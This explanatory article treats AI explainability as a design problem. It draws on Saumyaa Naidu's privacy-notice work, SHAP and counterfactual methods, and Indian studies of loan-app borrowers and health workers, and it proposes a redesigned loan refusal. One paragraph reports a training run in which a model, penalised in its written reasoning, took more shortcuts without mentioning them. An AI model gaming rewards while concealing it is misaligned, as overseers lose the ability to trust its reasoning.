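# Saumyaa Naidu on explaining AI systems through design

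## Who Saumyaa Naidu is and why explanation is a design question

Saumyaa Naidu is a design researcher who has worked with the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), a research organisation in India that studies digital technology and public policy. Much of her published work concerns the parts of digital systems that people deal with directly, such as privacy notices, consent buttons and voice interfaces. Explainability in artificial intelligence is a similar problem. It is the extent to which the people concerned can get an understandable account of why an AI system produced an output. It can be treated as a design problem because the account has to reach people in a form they can use, while it still matters.

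Naidu seems not to have published that case, or at least not anywhere easy to find. A June 2025 copy of her own list of works includes nothing on AI explainability, and searches of the web, research archives and news found nothing either, so it would be wrong to attribute a thesis on it to her. Her writing from 2018 and 2020 deals with a related problem, which is that people receive information about a system and still don't understand what it does with their data. The evidence on AI explanations themselves comes from other researchers.

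### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

Writers on AI often use these three words interchangeably. To see how they differ, suppose a tailor applies for a small loan through a phone app, and a minute later the app shows a refusal.

Transparency means disclosing facts about the system, such as that a model scored the application, that it relied on payment history and phone records, and which company answers for the result. Interpretability is how far someone can follow the model's own workings without a separate explaining tool. If the lender scores applicants on six questions with fixed points for each, a clerk can add up the score by hand and see where it fell short, which isn't possible with a neural network that has millions of internal numbers. Explainability is whether the tailor gets an understandable account of why the application was rejected.

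A lender can have any one of these without the others. It could publish the entire model and the tailor might still not understand it. Radhakrishnan and Sinha (2020), in *Towards Algorithmic Transparency*, use the word inscrutability for models that are open to inspection but still defeat human understanding. The six-question scorecard could be perfectly interpretable and still not help the tailor if the lender keeps it at head office. Or the lender with the neural network might send the tailor a clear sentence about irregular income, produced after the fact by a separate method (a post-hoc explanation). The tailor would understand the sentence, but it might misstate what the model did. This last case should worry designers most, because good wording can make a false explanation more convincing.

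### Naidu's design research, 2018 to 2022

CIS works on many subjects. The Mozilla Foundation's *Senior Fellow, Trustworthy AI*, a profile of Amber Sinha, the centre's executive director until June 2022, lists privacy, identity, AI, cybersecurity and free speech among the research programmes Sinha led. Naidu worked on the design side. Besides work on privacy, identity and voice, Naidu lists a workshop and illustrations on how the media depict cybersecurity (2018), and a handbook of better images that CIS made with the group Design Beku (2019). Later entries cover the role of design in how social media in India portray protests (2022) and online spaces for feminist content (2024).

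Naidu's earliest text that bears closely on explanation is a May 2018 blog post, *Design Concerns in Creating Privacy Notices*. In it, Naidu (2018) asked why privacy notices fail to inform the people they address, and how much of the failure comes from design. Earlier research had concluded that most people ignore the notices. Naidu worked from a model of informed consent by Batya Friedman, Peyina Lin and Jessica Miller, which has six components: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence, agreement and minimal distraction. The first two together make a person informed. A company that sets out all its data practices in an unbroken block of text has disclosed them but failed to make them comprehensible, and in Naidu's view a policy doesn't protect someone who hasn't read or understood it. The post is relevant to AI mainly because the gap between disclosure and comprehension closely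 resembles the gap between transparency and explainability.

Naidu inspected the structure, navigation and visuals of privacy notices from Apple, Twitter, Facebook, LinkedIn and Uber, and then of some Indian ones. Any user could set a destination and confirm a ride in Uber's app, but its privacy notice was complex and unclear, almost as if nobody had designed it. Three Indian companies, Swiggy (food delivery), 99acres (property listings) and Paytm (payments), had text-only notices with no clear hierarchy. Ola Cabs sent its users to a PDF. The Uber comparison is useful because it suggests that the company had the skill to make things clear and used it to sell rides. It doesn't establish that readers would have understood a better notice. Naidu drew up a sample notice in layers, from very short to complete, but reports no test of it with users.

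Naidu put part of the blame on her own profession. She wrote that most communication designers think privacy notices are outside their expertise and that the company has already made most of the decisions by the time they join. She wanted designers involved early enough to learn how data moves through a system and to help decide whether it needs a notice, who should receive one and what the notice should cover. In this view, design includes choosing the content, which is a bigger part of the job than producing a clean layout. Similarly, a designer who joins an AI project after the engineers have chosen an explanation method can only change how its output is presented.

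Three months later, in *Use of Visuals and Nudges in Privacy Notices*, Naidu (2018) took up a suggestion by B.N. Srikrishna, the retired Supreme Court judge who was then helping to draft India's data protection law. Srikrishna had asked whether consent forms should carry pictorial warnings like those on cigarette packets. He thought the average Indian did not realise how much data they generated, and he raised the use of English in consent forms and the need to consider literacy and language.

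Naidu liked the pictures better than the comparison with cigarette warnings. She noted that it is debatable whether those warnings work and that manufacturers treat them as a way to discharge their responsibility. She feared that companies would do the same with privacy notices. Smoking also has a fairly obvious harm and an obvious better choice, whereas the harm from reused data is hard to demonstrate and people differ in how much they want to share. This complicates nudging, the practice of designing a choice so that people lean towards one option while the others stay open, because somebody has to decide which option is good for them. Naidu accepted nudges that inform, such as telling users how many people would see their data, but objected to default settings that push them to share it. An explanation of an AI decision can also nudge. For example, a lender could word its refusal so that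 the tailor feels the matter is closed, and not mention that an appeal is possible.

The judge's committee produced a draft bill in 2018. A revised version, the Personal Data Protection Bill, reached parliament in December 2019, but the government withdrew it in 2022. In *The PDP Bill 2019 Through the Lens of Privacy by Design*, Naidu, Sheshadri and colleagues (2020) asked what the bill would mean for the screens people see. They assessed it against privacy by design, Ann Cavoukian's idea from the 1990s that privacy should be the default setting and part of a product from its first stage. They mapped the bill's main parties (the individual, the company holding the data and the regulator), with the individual at the centre, and marked the "touchpoints" where information passes between them, such as notices, consent forms and audit reports.

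The four authors used the map to identify specific problems with the bill. An auditor could give a company a data trust score, but the company could choose whether to show it to users. The authors wanted users to see the score before signing up. They also wanted notices to include ways to seek redress. These criticisms rested on a more general argument that a company can follow the letter of a regulation and still manipulate people through its interface, which would make a legal right to information only as useful as the design that delivers it.

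Naidu and colleagues also give a good reason not to expect too much from design. Critics of notice and consent object that it leaves individuals to protect themselves. People often choose a short-term benefit over long-term privacy, even after being told the implications. In many cases they also have no real choice, because they can't use the service unless they agree. Better typography won't fix these problems. The tailor is in a similar position if the explanation is excellent but there is nobody at the lender to complain to.

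The next two strands of work moved away from notices. Naidu describes the digital identity research, from 2019 to 2021, as a systems-thinking approach to assessing identity systems in Nigeria, India, the United Kingdom and Estonia. A 2020 podcast covered the use of design methods in that policy research. A decision guide followed in 2022, for which Naidu designed a toolkit to help different parties conceptualise a digital identity system. The design brief for *Making Voices Heard*, from 2020 to 2022, was to find out what it would take to make voice interfaces in India inclusive, accessible and protective of privacy. Voice is relevant to explanation in India because, as Srikrishna had pointed out, literacy and language limit what a written form can do there.

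*Towards Algorithmic Transparency*, a June 2020 policy brief from the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), could easily mislead a reader looking for Naidu's views on AI. It credits her and Akash Sheshadri for design, but Radhakrishnan and Sinha wrote it, and the arguments are theirs. The design credit shows that she worked on how the brief looked, but not whether she agreed with it. The brief came out of CIS's Regulatory Practices Lab, which had support from Google and Facebook, according to CIS. Naidu also did not write *Comments on the Working Document*, the centre's response to the Indian government's 2020 draft on responsible AI, which is by Mohandas, Basu and Tandon.

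### Explainable to whom?

The tailor, the engineer who maintains the lender's model and an official who inspects the lender could all ask why the app refused the loan, but they would need different answers. The phrase "explainable to whom?" comes from The Gradient's *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, a first-person essay by a researcher who had spent years building systems that explain themselves in plain English. The researcher defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and explainability as something that an explainer and a listener work out between them. A self-driving car's engineer and its passenger may want quite different explanations, so a designer has to know the listener before choosing what to say or even what data to collect.

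The essay's main evidence comes from a consulting job. A technology company had built an AI system to help security analysts manage firewall settings. People open ports and forget to close them, and as these ports pile up they leave a network exposed. The system was accurate and gave technical explanations for its recommendations, but hardly anyone used it. The team's director assumed it needed better models and better-written explanations. The researcher instead interviewed and surveyed the people involved, studied them at work and ran design sessions with them.

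The obstacle was outside the model. An analyst who followed a bad recommendation would take the blame, while the analysts thought the machine would face no consequences. They also had no legitimate way to contest its output, so they ignored it. They wanted to see what colleagues had done with similar recommendations, when, and why. The researcher calls this social transparency and reports that use of the system rose steeply once it included a version of this.

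This is a single case, reported without figures by the person who solved the problem and advocates the approach, so it can't show how common the problem is. It does count against the belief that revealing how a model works is enough, because these analysts had an accurate system and a technical account of its reasoning and still didn't act. They were better off than the tailor in one respect, since they could ignore the machine.

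That difference matters for design because designers usually study users, and the person who most needs an explanation may not be a user. Radhakrishnan and Sinha distinguish a system's primary user from the party it affects. If a university runs application essays through software, the university is the user, and the applicants are affected by the software's mistakes. The applicants may never see an interface that designers could change. The audience for explanations also changes over a system's life. Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues studied this in *Who needs to know what, when?* through interviews about explanations at different stages of an AI project.

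International policy now gives some attention to the people AI systems affect. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles influenced many later ones, asks for enough disclosure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and can challenge the outcome. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, goes further and defines explainability to include whether affected people can understand a system in the society where it operates. By that definition, a lender's model would not be explainable just because the lender's engineers could explain its output.

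It remains unclear whose job it is to explain AI systems. Software developers often do it, but Gilles, Mekonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond SHAP and Anchors*, found in a large experiment that developers struggle to design explanations that are meaningful to end users. (SHAP and Anchors are two technical methods for explaining a model's output.) In 2018, Naidu complained that designers thought privacy notices were someone else's job. If designers think the same about AI explanations, which nobody seems to have checked, they are leaving the work to developers who struggle with it.

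## What users in India need and what technical methods give them

Developers who have to explain an AI system to people in India have little research to guide them. Okolo, Dell and Vashistha (2022), in *Making AI Explainable in the Global South*, searched the literature in late 2021 and found only 16 papers on explainable AI in the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. India received more attention than anywhere else. Thirteen papers applied a technical method, but only three involved the people who would use the system, and only one included an attempt to deploy it. Two interview studies, one with borrowers and one with health workers, now provide more detail on India.

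### Borrowers who blame themselves

For *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability*, Ramesh, Wang and colleagues (2022) interviewed people in much the same position as the fictional tailor who applied for a loan by phone, including some tailors. They spoke by phone or video, in four languages, to 29 users of instant loan apps, mainly in the southern states of Karnataka and Tamil Nadu. Nineteen had low or lower-middle incomes, and all had lost a lot of income in the pandemic. The apps lend small sums, from about 500 rupees ($7), often to people who can't borrow from a bank. They score applicants with machine learning, using credit history and phone data. According to the apps' privacy policies, the phone data can include location, handset model and text messages about money.

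Most of the borrowers were grateful. Banks had sent them back and forth for documents they didn't have, and local moneylenders had harassed some of them. An app could pay out in minutes without the neighbours finding out. One man compared the app to a friend in need. A woman who worried about hackers reasoned that people pledge gold for a gold loan, so for a digital loan they have to pledge their information. Another man lost friends and his job after a lender sent his photo and loan details to his contacts. The interviewees knew such things happened, but very few criticised the platforms.

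Borrowers didn't demand reasons after a refusal either. One woman was confident that she was creditworthy, but when an app turned her down without explanation, she decided she had probably made a typing mistake. Another borrower felt a gate had closed and that it was better not to ask these apps for money again. Ramesh and colleagues found that experiences like these made people ashamed and less likely to seek help. The borrowers came up with their own explanations, which didn't blame the lender. Before being told how the model worked, they needed to hear that the mistake might be the lender's and that they were entitled to ask about it.

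The researchers had no comparison group of borrowers who did receive reasons, so the woman might have blamed herself anyway. Several participants were delighted to take part because they wanted to thank the loan companies, so the sample may lean towards satisfied customers. Although 29 interviews can't show how common self-blame is, they do show that designers shouldn't assume users are suspicious and will read an explanation and then complain.

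Designers also should not assume that each phone has one user. Relatives and close friends often downloaded the apps, filled in the applications and managed the payments for borrowers. Some people borrowed on another person's device. One woman used her husband's phone because she suspected that his higher salary and credit cards would raise the limit, and she advised a friend to do the same. If the app had refused her and given "irregular income" as the reason, it would have been unclear whose income that was.

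### How feature attribution works

The usual technical answer to "why did the model refuse me?" is a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for the output. The two dominant methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of one case, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the inputs as the team members and the model's output as the winnings.

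SHAP breaks an output into a sum:

f(x) = φ0 + Σφi

In this formula, f(x) is the model's output for applicant x, φ0 is the average output over a reference group of applicants, and φi is the amount credited to input i. In an invented example, a lender's model scores applicants from 0 to 1, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.50. The average score is 0.62, and the tailor scores 0.38.

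| Input | Effect on score | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | | 0.62 |
| Irregular income | −0.14 | 0.48 |
| Thin credit file | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Old phone | −0.03 | 0.33 |
| Past repayments | +0.05 | 0.38 |

To calculate these effects, the method starts from the average score of 0.62 and sets the inputs to the tailor's values one at a time. At each step, it lets the remaining inputs vary as they do among other applicants and records how much the average score changes. In any order, the changes add up to −0.24, the change from 0.62 to 0.38.

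The individual steps can depend on the order, though. Suppose irregular income lowers the score more when the applicant has little credit history, so that it takes off 0.12 if it comes before the credit file and 0.16 if it comes after. The thin file then lowers the score by 0.14 if it comes after income and by 0.10 if it comes before. Together they lower it by 0.26 in either order. SHAP averages over all possible orders, which gives 0.14 for income and 0.12 for the file. The phone and the repayments have the same effect wherever they come in this example. In symbols, φi is the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over every order, where S is the set of inputs revealed before i and v(S) is the average score with those inputs fixed. Four inputs have 24 possible orders, but twenty have more than two quintillion, so software often has to use approximations or shortcuts.

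The table shows precisely how much each input contributed to the model's output. This would be of some use to the tailor, who would learn that income counted for more than the phone, but it wouldn't show whether the income data were right. Perhaps half of the customers pay in cash or into a relative's account, and the lender's software only reads bank messages on the tailor's phone. SHAP would still give −0.14, because it doesn't check whether its inputs are accurate. The table also doesn't name anyone who could review the refusal, and further calculation on the model couldn't identify that person.

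The tailor also can't use the 0.14 to work out what to change. It compares the tailor with a mixture of other applicants, some of whom also have irregular incomes, and averages the comparison over different orders. Adding 0.14 back to 0.38 gives 0.52, which is over the approval threshold, but this doesn't mean that a regular income would have secured the loan. To find that out, someone has to change that part of the application and run the model again.

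### Counterfactual explanations

In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a method that works roughly this way. It produces a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the output to change. For the tailor, software would search for an altered application x′ that satisfies f(x′) ≥ 0.50 while keeping d(x, x′), the distance from the real application, as small as possible. In this invented example, the search might find that the score would have been 0.53 with deposits in each of the last six months. The tailor could understand that without knowing about averages or orders, and the lender could produce it without revealing the model's inner workings.

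Much of the difficulty is in defining "distance", because somebody has to decide whether one more repaid loan is a bigger change than a newer phone. They also have to decide which inputs the search should leave alone, such as age, and which altered application to show, since there are usually many that would pass. The closest one may require a change the applicant can't make. For example, a tailor who earns most of the year's money in the wedding season can't decide to have a regular income. A counterfactual also describes the model as it was on the day of the refusal. If the lender retrains it before the tailor reapplies, six months of deposits may no longer be enough.

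Some of the borrowers whom Ramesh and colleagues interviewed already reasoned this way on their own. The woman with her husband's phone had guessed that the same request from a different profile would do better. Another borrower, who identified as dark-skinned, talked about lightening a photo with an editing app to get around problems with the lender's technology, and joked that if the lenders were grand thieves, the borrowers were only petty ones. A lender might take this as a reason to explain less, because applicants who know what counts can fake it. That worry is fair for inputs that are easy to fake, but these borrowers were looking for ways around the system when nobody had explained anything to them, and their guesses could easily have been wrong.

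### What health workers saw in the explanations

LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals are now about a decade old, and researchers increasingly judge such methods by how people interpret their output. Gilles and colleagues did this in their 2025 experiment with developers. In the most detailed test in India, *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value* (2024), Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues showed simplified LIME and SHAP explanations to 35 community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh, a large, poor northern state.

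The workers, all women, go door to door giving family planning advice and caring for mothers and newborns. They had 14 years of experience on average, 28 of them had no more than a high-school education, and most had never heard of AI. Each used a tablet app to photograph a baby doll that the researchers had coloured yellow. The app then displayed a rating of how severe the baby's jaundice was and two sets of pictures explaining the rating. The app used no AI; the researchers had chosen the ratings in advance and mocked up the pictures, which let them study how people read an explanation without first building a medical system.

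The researchers had already tried to make the pictures easier to understand. The text was in Hindi, and they had removed the red that LIME and SHAP normally use, because staff at a local partner organisation warned that red means danger in public health messages. All 35 workers still struggled. Only one could use the colour bar key well. Many read −0.000010 as 10. One woman took "95% confidence" for a body temperature in Fahrenheit, but that reading didn't fit the 3% and 2% beside the other pictures. When the researchers made the less likely ratings smaller instead, several workers thought they were looking at children of different ages.

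A less obvious misreading was probably more serious. The coloured areas were supposed to mark the parts of the photo that had counted towards the rating, but the workers thought they marked the parts of the baby that had jaundice. This made little practical difference in the mock-up, because the researchers had placed the marks according to a medical rule about how yellowing spreads through the body, but it could matter a lot with a real model. If a yellow lamp discoloured the baby's feet in the photo and the model rated the jaundice as severe, marks on the feet ought to help a health worker spot the error, but they would seem to confirm the rating if she read them as symptoms.

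The workers weren't inclined to look for errors anyway. They compared the app to a thermometer, and one said that a machine can never be wrong. When an explanation went against their intuition, they doubted their own knowledge of jaundice. Okolo and colleagues found that the explanations strengthened most workers' already high trust. They connect this with "AI authority", people's readiness to accept AI decisions without fully understanding what AI can do. The term comes from a 2022 study of Indian users by Shivani Kapania and colleagues. The borrowers' deference to loan apps looks similar, although they also had money at stake.

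An awkward translation led one worker to understand that the app's answer was uncertain and that a doctor would give the real diagnosis. The closest Hindi word for "predicted" can also mean "prophecy". Her understanding was more accurate than that of most of her colleagues. When the researchers replaced colours with circles, squares and written labels, a few workers began to read the pictures correctly with some help, but most still thought the pictures showed symptoms.

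The workers still wanted explanations, because they hoped to learn more about jaundice and to persuade families to take a diagnosis seriously. One worker, though, feared that too much detail would make villagers panic, and another said the explanations should stay in the app only if she and her colleagues could understand them. The workers wanted to see the symptoms behind the rating, in the medical terms they already used with families.

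Okolo (2024) separately interviewed 12 practitioners who work on AI for social good, with a focus on projects in the Global South, and found that many didn't use explanation methods. They lacked the expertise or couldn't fit the methods into their work, and they saw less value in explanations for people with little experience of AI or digital technology. The health workers' enthusiasm for explanations is fairly weak evidence against that last reason, because people who have just spent an interview discussing explanations with three visiting researchers are likely to say that explanations are good.

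The researchers in the jaundice study also didn't test whether an explanation could help a worker catch a wrong rating, and they couldn't tell whether the trouble came from their drawings, the complexity of jaundice, or LIME and SHAP themselves. More encouragingly, Sahil Deo found in a doctoral thesis on automated financial advisers that both novice and seasoned investors could use explanations designed around their needs. But investors can usually take their money elsewhere if they don't like the answer, so they are a poor guide to how the tailor would fare.

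### Reasons written by a chatbot

A language-model chatbot could explain the refusal in a few sentences of Hindi or Tamil instead of colour bars and decimals, and then answer questions. The explanation might still be wrong. If a separate model scored the application, the chatbot cannot report what that model did unless the lender passes on the information. Without it, the chatbot can only produce a reason that sounds likely.

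Even a model's account of its own work can leave out what drove the result. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty to this written reasoning. The penalty was for shortcuts, which are ways to get a good score without properly doing the task. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The reasoning looked better but had become a worse guide to what the model was doing. Google cites this episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

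This was a single training accident, and it didn't involve explanations for customers, but lenders could easily make a similar mistake. A company embarrassed to mention an applicant's handset might train its chatbot not to bring it up. The resulting system could still mark people down for old phones without telling them.

### What developers and auditors get from the technical methods

Feature attribution is useful even though health workers couldn't read it, because it was meant mainly for other people, such as developers and auditors. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, says interpretable AI helps developers understand why a system behaves as it does, find its vulnerabilities and verify its outputs. It also lists compliance with regulatory standards as a reason for wanting interpretable AI. The tailor's lender could use attributions even if the tailor doesn't know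 what φ means. A developer there could collect them for 10,000 refusals, notice that old phones lower the scores of nearly all the poorer applicants, and ask whether the phone helps to predict repayment or only identifies the poor. An auditor could compare the attributions for women and men.

*Model Interpretability, Explainable AI and the Right to Information* (Joshi, 2019), a submission to an Indian AI conference, argues that most studies treat explainability as a way to understand and improve models, and that this has limited relevance to how people encounter those models in real life.

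Experts can misread attributions too. If the lender removes the phone's age from its model, the table will show nothing for that input, but the model may get much the same information from the phone's memory and storage, which loan apps also collect. An auditor would have to check the related inputs together. The figures could then help the tailor indirectly, because an auditor could compare them with the reasons the lender sends out. If the phone regularly lowers scores and no refusal mentions it, the lender should explain why.

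## Design interventions and ways of communicating an explanation

A lender that knows exactly why its model refused the tailor still has to decide what to tell the tailor, when, and in what form. Naidu has made detailed proposals about such decisions for privacy notices and voice interfaces. The idea that these proposals would also work for explanations of AI decisions is an inference, not something she has argued.

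### What Naidu recommends

Naidu's main technique is the layered notice, which starts with a short message and offers more detail to anyone who wants it. She took the idea from earlier privacy work and recommended it in both of her 2018 posts for the Centre for Internet and Society. In 2020, she and her colleagues applied it to India's data protection bill. *Making Voices Heard*, her 2022 design brief, collects advice on spoken interfaces. The table combines the four texts.

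| Intervention | When it appears | What it contains | What the user can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very short notice | Just before the user shares data | Company's name, main uses of the data, contact details | Allow or refuse, with neither button favoured |
| Condensed notice | At sign-up, above the full notice | Data collected, sharing, choices, a diagram of where the data goes | Jump to any topic in the full notice |
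| Full notice | At sign-up and at any time afterwards | All the legal details, including how to complain | Complain or withdraw consent |
| Notification | When the company shares data, finds it inaccurate or suffers a leak | What happened and, after a leak, the consequences | Ask for a correction or follow the steps given |
| Spoken message | During a voice interaction | Brief information first | Hear more, hear it again or read it as text |

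These interventions are all for people who use a service, but different data practices affect different people, so Naidu wants designers to offer a range of notices and levels of control. She also wants the condensed and full notices to cover topics in the same order and in the same words, which should help readers look up a single point in more detail.

Naidu thinks icons beside the headings make a summary more inviting but don't reduce how much people have to read. She prefers icons that show at a glance which data a company does and doesn't collect, and diagrams that show where the data goes. In August 2018, she added that visuals should help people decide what to do next.

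Much of the voice brief reports what designers and developers told Naidu. The team behind Niki, an Indian app with a voice interface, found everyday translations more useful than literary ones. Jai Nanavati of Navana Tech, which makes voice products for people with little experience of technology, pointed out that nobody can remember 20 or 30 banking options read aloud. His company combines recordings with icons. Preeti Sheokand, a conversation designer, wanted a text version of any spoken privacy notice. Naidu's conclusion was more guarded, and she wrote that existing voice products don't demonstrably close the gap for marginalised communities. Written notices have problems too. Naidu and colleagues cite a study of 48 Indian financial technology companies, only two of which had a privacy policy in an Indian language.

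A lender would need to adapt these ideas to explain a refusal. Everyone can receive the same privacy notice before making a decision, but an explanation comes after the lender's decision and has to fit one applicant. The most important button is therefore the one that lets the tailor dispute the result.

### Who, what and how

In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) propose a procedure specifically for AI explanations. The designer asks who needs the explanation, what they need explained, and how to deliver it.

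To answer "who", they sort people into developers, operators who use the output in their work (such as doctors and bankers), validators (such as auditors), and subjects (the people the decision affects). They describe each group by its goals, its technical knowledge and its knowledge of the field. One person can belong to several groups. The tailor is a subject, and the procedure rates subjects low on both kinds of knowledge. That is probably fair for knowledge of credit scoring, but the tailor knows far better than the lender when and how customers pay, and a good explanation should use that knowledge.

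The "what" step is mostly about choosing a technical method, on four criteria:

- **Scope:** whether it explains one decision or the model's general behaviour.
- **Focus:** whether it links inputs to outputs or traces the model's internal workings.
- **Access:** whether it needs to see inside the model.
- **Cost:** how much time and computing it takes. LIME and one common version of SHAP often have to query the model hundreds of times.

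The tailor needs an explanation of this one refusal in terms of the application, and the method must use few enough resources to run for every applicant. Dhar and colleagues suggest counterfactuals for subjects, but only as a starting point.

They compare numbers, pictures, text and interactive tools as ways of communicating an explanation. They match numbers with developers and plain text with subjects, and think pictures work well for operators and subjects who need to take something in at a glance. That seems optimistic, since Okolo and colleagues found that health workers in Uttar Pradesh had trouble reading coloured marks on a photo.

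The procedure's worked example is a model that predicts which heart patients will soon be back in hospital. Its predictions are explained to a doctor using SHAP, in a bar chart with a sentence underneath. Dhar and colleagues point out that the patient gets no explanation and that the chart can't show whether a factor such as past hospital stays partly reflects poverty. They don't mention that the sentence doesn't match the chart. The chart's top three factors are a recent emergency visit, low sodium and high blood pressure, but the sentence replaces blood pressure with "multiple prior readmissions". This is probably a slip, and the hospital is imaginary, but a real system could easily make the same mistake when it turns figures into prose, so somebody has to check the sentence against the numbers.

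Naidu's work covers timing, which has no separate step in Dhar and colleagues' procedure. Their procedure has the designer help choose the explanation method, the kind of early decision that Naidu complained designers weren't involved in. A lender could sensibly use both. Dhar and colleagues present their example as a thought experiment, so it doesn't show that explanations designed this way work better.

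### A redesigned refusal

The redesign below is an illustration, and nobody has tested it. It uses the invented application from the previous section. In place of a bare refusal, the app would show this opening screen:

> We did not approve your loan today. A computer program made this decision.
>
> The program found deposits in only 2 of the last 6 months. It used the bank messages on this phone.
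>
> This may be wrong if customers pay you in cash or into another account.
>
> Buttons: **Correct this** | **Ask a person to check** | **Listen** | **More details**

The message opens with the result because the tailor wants to know that first. It has no introduction about how much the lender values its customers. Naidu noticed that Apple and LinkedIn began their privacy notices by declaring their respect for privacy, and she suspected they did this to make readers trust the company and skip the rest.

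The reason is a fact the tailor can check. "Irregular income" would be a judgement, and −0.14 would be meaningless to most applicants. In Northeastern University's *Inside the project to make AI explainable for all*, the researcher Upol Ehsan says that a deep, feature-level explanation is "not actionable or contestable" for most lay users. The words "on this phone" are there because families share phones, and the program may have read a husband's messages instead of his wife's. The last sentence before the buttons states that the program may be wrong, because borrowers who get no reason can end up blaming themselves.

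"Correct this" would open a list of the six months. The tailor could mark the months that look wrong and add a photo of the order book or a relative's bank statement. The lender would then run the model again. Asking for evidence makes it harder to invent an income. "Ask a person to check" would give the tailor a reference number, a phone number and a date for the reply. This button would serve no purpose unless the lender employs a reviewer with the authority to reverse the refusal.

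Both buttons belong on the opening screen, at the same size. With layering, a company can comply with a rule while placing the inconvenient part one tap further away. Naidu and colleagues describe a field experiment on pop-ups that ask website visitors to accept tracking, in which more people consented when the first page had no opt-out button. A lender that moved the review button to "More details" could expect fewer requests for review, even if its decisions had not improved.

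The "More details" page would give the counterfactual, which is that the program would have approved this application with deposits in each of the last six months. It would add that the lender may change the program, so approval next time isn't guaranteed. The counterfactual isn't on the opening screen because a tailor with seasonal work can't act on it. The page would also show that the short credit history and the old phone lowered the score and that past repayments raised it. It would leave out the decimals, which many of the health workers misread. A link would lead to the full record, with the data used, the date and the model version, for a relative, adviser or auditor helping the tailor.

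The "Listen" button would play a recording in the language the tailor chose at sign-up:

> We did not approve your loan today. The program found money coming in during only two of the last six months. If that is wrong, press 1. To ask a person to check, press 2. To hear this again, press 3. To hear more, press 4.

A native speaker should write and record this in ordinary speech. In Hindi, for example, the speaker would use the everyday word "loan" rather than the formal "rin". The numbered instructions follow the voice brief's example of Avaaj Otalo, a phone service that has given Indian farmers agricultural information since 2008 and that switched to explicit prompts to avoid confusion. Four options are also few enough to remember. The recording should play only when the tailor taps the button. Akshay Kore, a product designer whom Naidu interviewed, warned that people may not want to discuss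 private matters with a machine in public. Some borrowers like loan apps because their neighbours don't find out about the loan.

### Tests of similar designs

Some of these choices have support from user studies, although neither of the two most relevant is described as a study of people in India. A summary by AI-ALOE, a US research institute for AI in adult education, describes a 2025 conference paper in which Lingqing Wang and colleagues tested how 87 people responded to AI explanations in everyday situations. Comprehensibility mattered most. Contrastive explanations, which give the reason for one result rather than another, often had negative effects, even though researchers commonly recommend them. Participants were also not very ready to accept explanations in general.

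The result on contrast raises doubts about counterfactuals, which are closely related. A contrast may give readers two outcomes to think about when they were already struggling with one. This is another reason to begin with a plain fact and keep the counterfactual for people who ask for more. The counterfactual is still worth offering, because somebody who needs the money may care more about what would have changed the answer than somebody reading about an everyday scenario would.

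The evidence on layering comes from Muralidhar's doctoral thesis, *Operationalizing Transparency in AI Systems through Progressive Disclosure in User Interface Design* (2025). Progressive disclosure means revealing information gradually, as a layered explanation does. Muralidhar built prototypes for two existing products and studied them through interviews and questionnaires. The study of Notion.ai, a writing tool, had thirty participants, and the explanations included highlighted keywords and a word cloud of the user's request. The study of Docus.ai, which gives medical information, had fifty participants and included interviews with eight doctors and eight medical students. The medical prototype put follow-up questions and diagnostic questions on different screens.

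The users favoured gradual disclosure in small chunks, and the order of the explanations mattered as well as the choice of technique. Muralidhar also found reasons to withhold some information. Too much detail about the writing tool could help people game it, and specific information about an illness carried risks for a possible patient. A lender also has to worry about people gaming its system, which is another reason to ask for evidence with a correction.

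These studies reasonably support short, plain, gradual explanations. But Muralidhar collected opinions about the prototypes, and people can like an explanation they have misunderstood. Neither study followed people as they challenged a real decision. An Indian lender would have to run its own tests in the languages its customers speak.

### Trust that the system hasn't earned

A lender could use everything in this section to make a bad decision look reasonable. A calm voice in the tailor's own language might suggest that the lender had considered the application carefully, when the model had missed half of the tailor's income. Dhar and colleagues raise this danger with loan refusals in particular, and warn that polished text can undermine accountability. Ari Waldman's *Privacy, Notice, and Design* (2018) found evidence of the same problem in privacy policies, where supposedly user-friendly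 designs could manipulate people into bad choices as easily as inform them. The risk may be greater where people already trust machines a lot, as the health workers did.

Bad design wouldn't solve this, since a confusing message hides a bad decision just as well. It is better to judge explanations by whether people understand them correctly and can use them to get mistakes fixed. Asking applicants whether a message was clear, or whether they trust the lender, won't show this. Dhar and colleagues note that people often believe they understand an explanation when they understand only part of it, and recommend that evaluations measure more than satisfaction and trust.

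A lender could test the redesigned message with mock applications. Suppose 200 volunteers receive a refusal, and the researchers have planted an error in the income records of half of them. Each volunteer explains the refusal in their own words and then decides whether to challenge it. If 180 say they are satisfied but only 20 of the 100 with false records challenge the refusal, the message has made people content without protecting them. A version that satisfied 120 people and led 70 of the 100 with false records to challenge the refusal would be better. The researchers would also have to count challenges from the 100 with accurate records, because if nearly all of them challenged the refusal too, the message would only be encouraging people to complain whether or not their records were wrong.

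Mock applications can't show whether challenges succeed, so the lender would have to track that in real use. A low success rate could mean that the complaints are weak or that the reviewers are approving whatever the model did. An outside auditor could find out which by re-examining a sample of the rejected challenges. For that, the lender would need to keep a record of what each applicant saw and what the reviewer did with the reply, similar to the audit trails that Dhar and colleagues recommend for hospitals.

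## How Indian AI policy treats explanation

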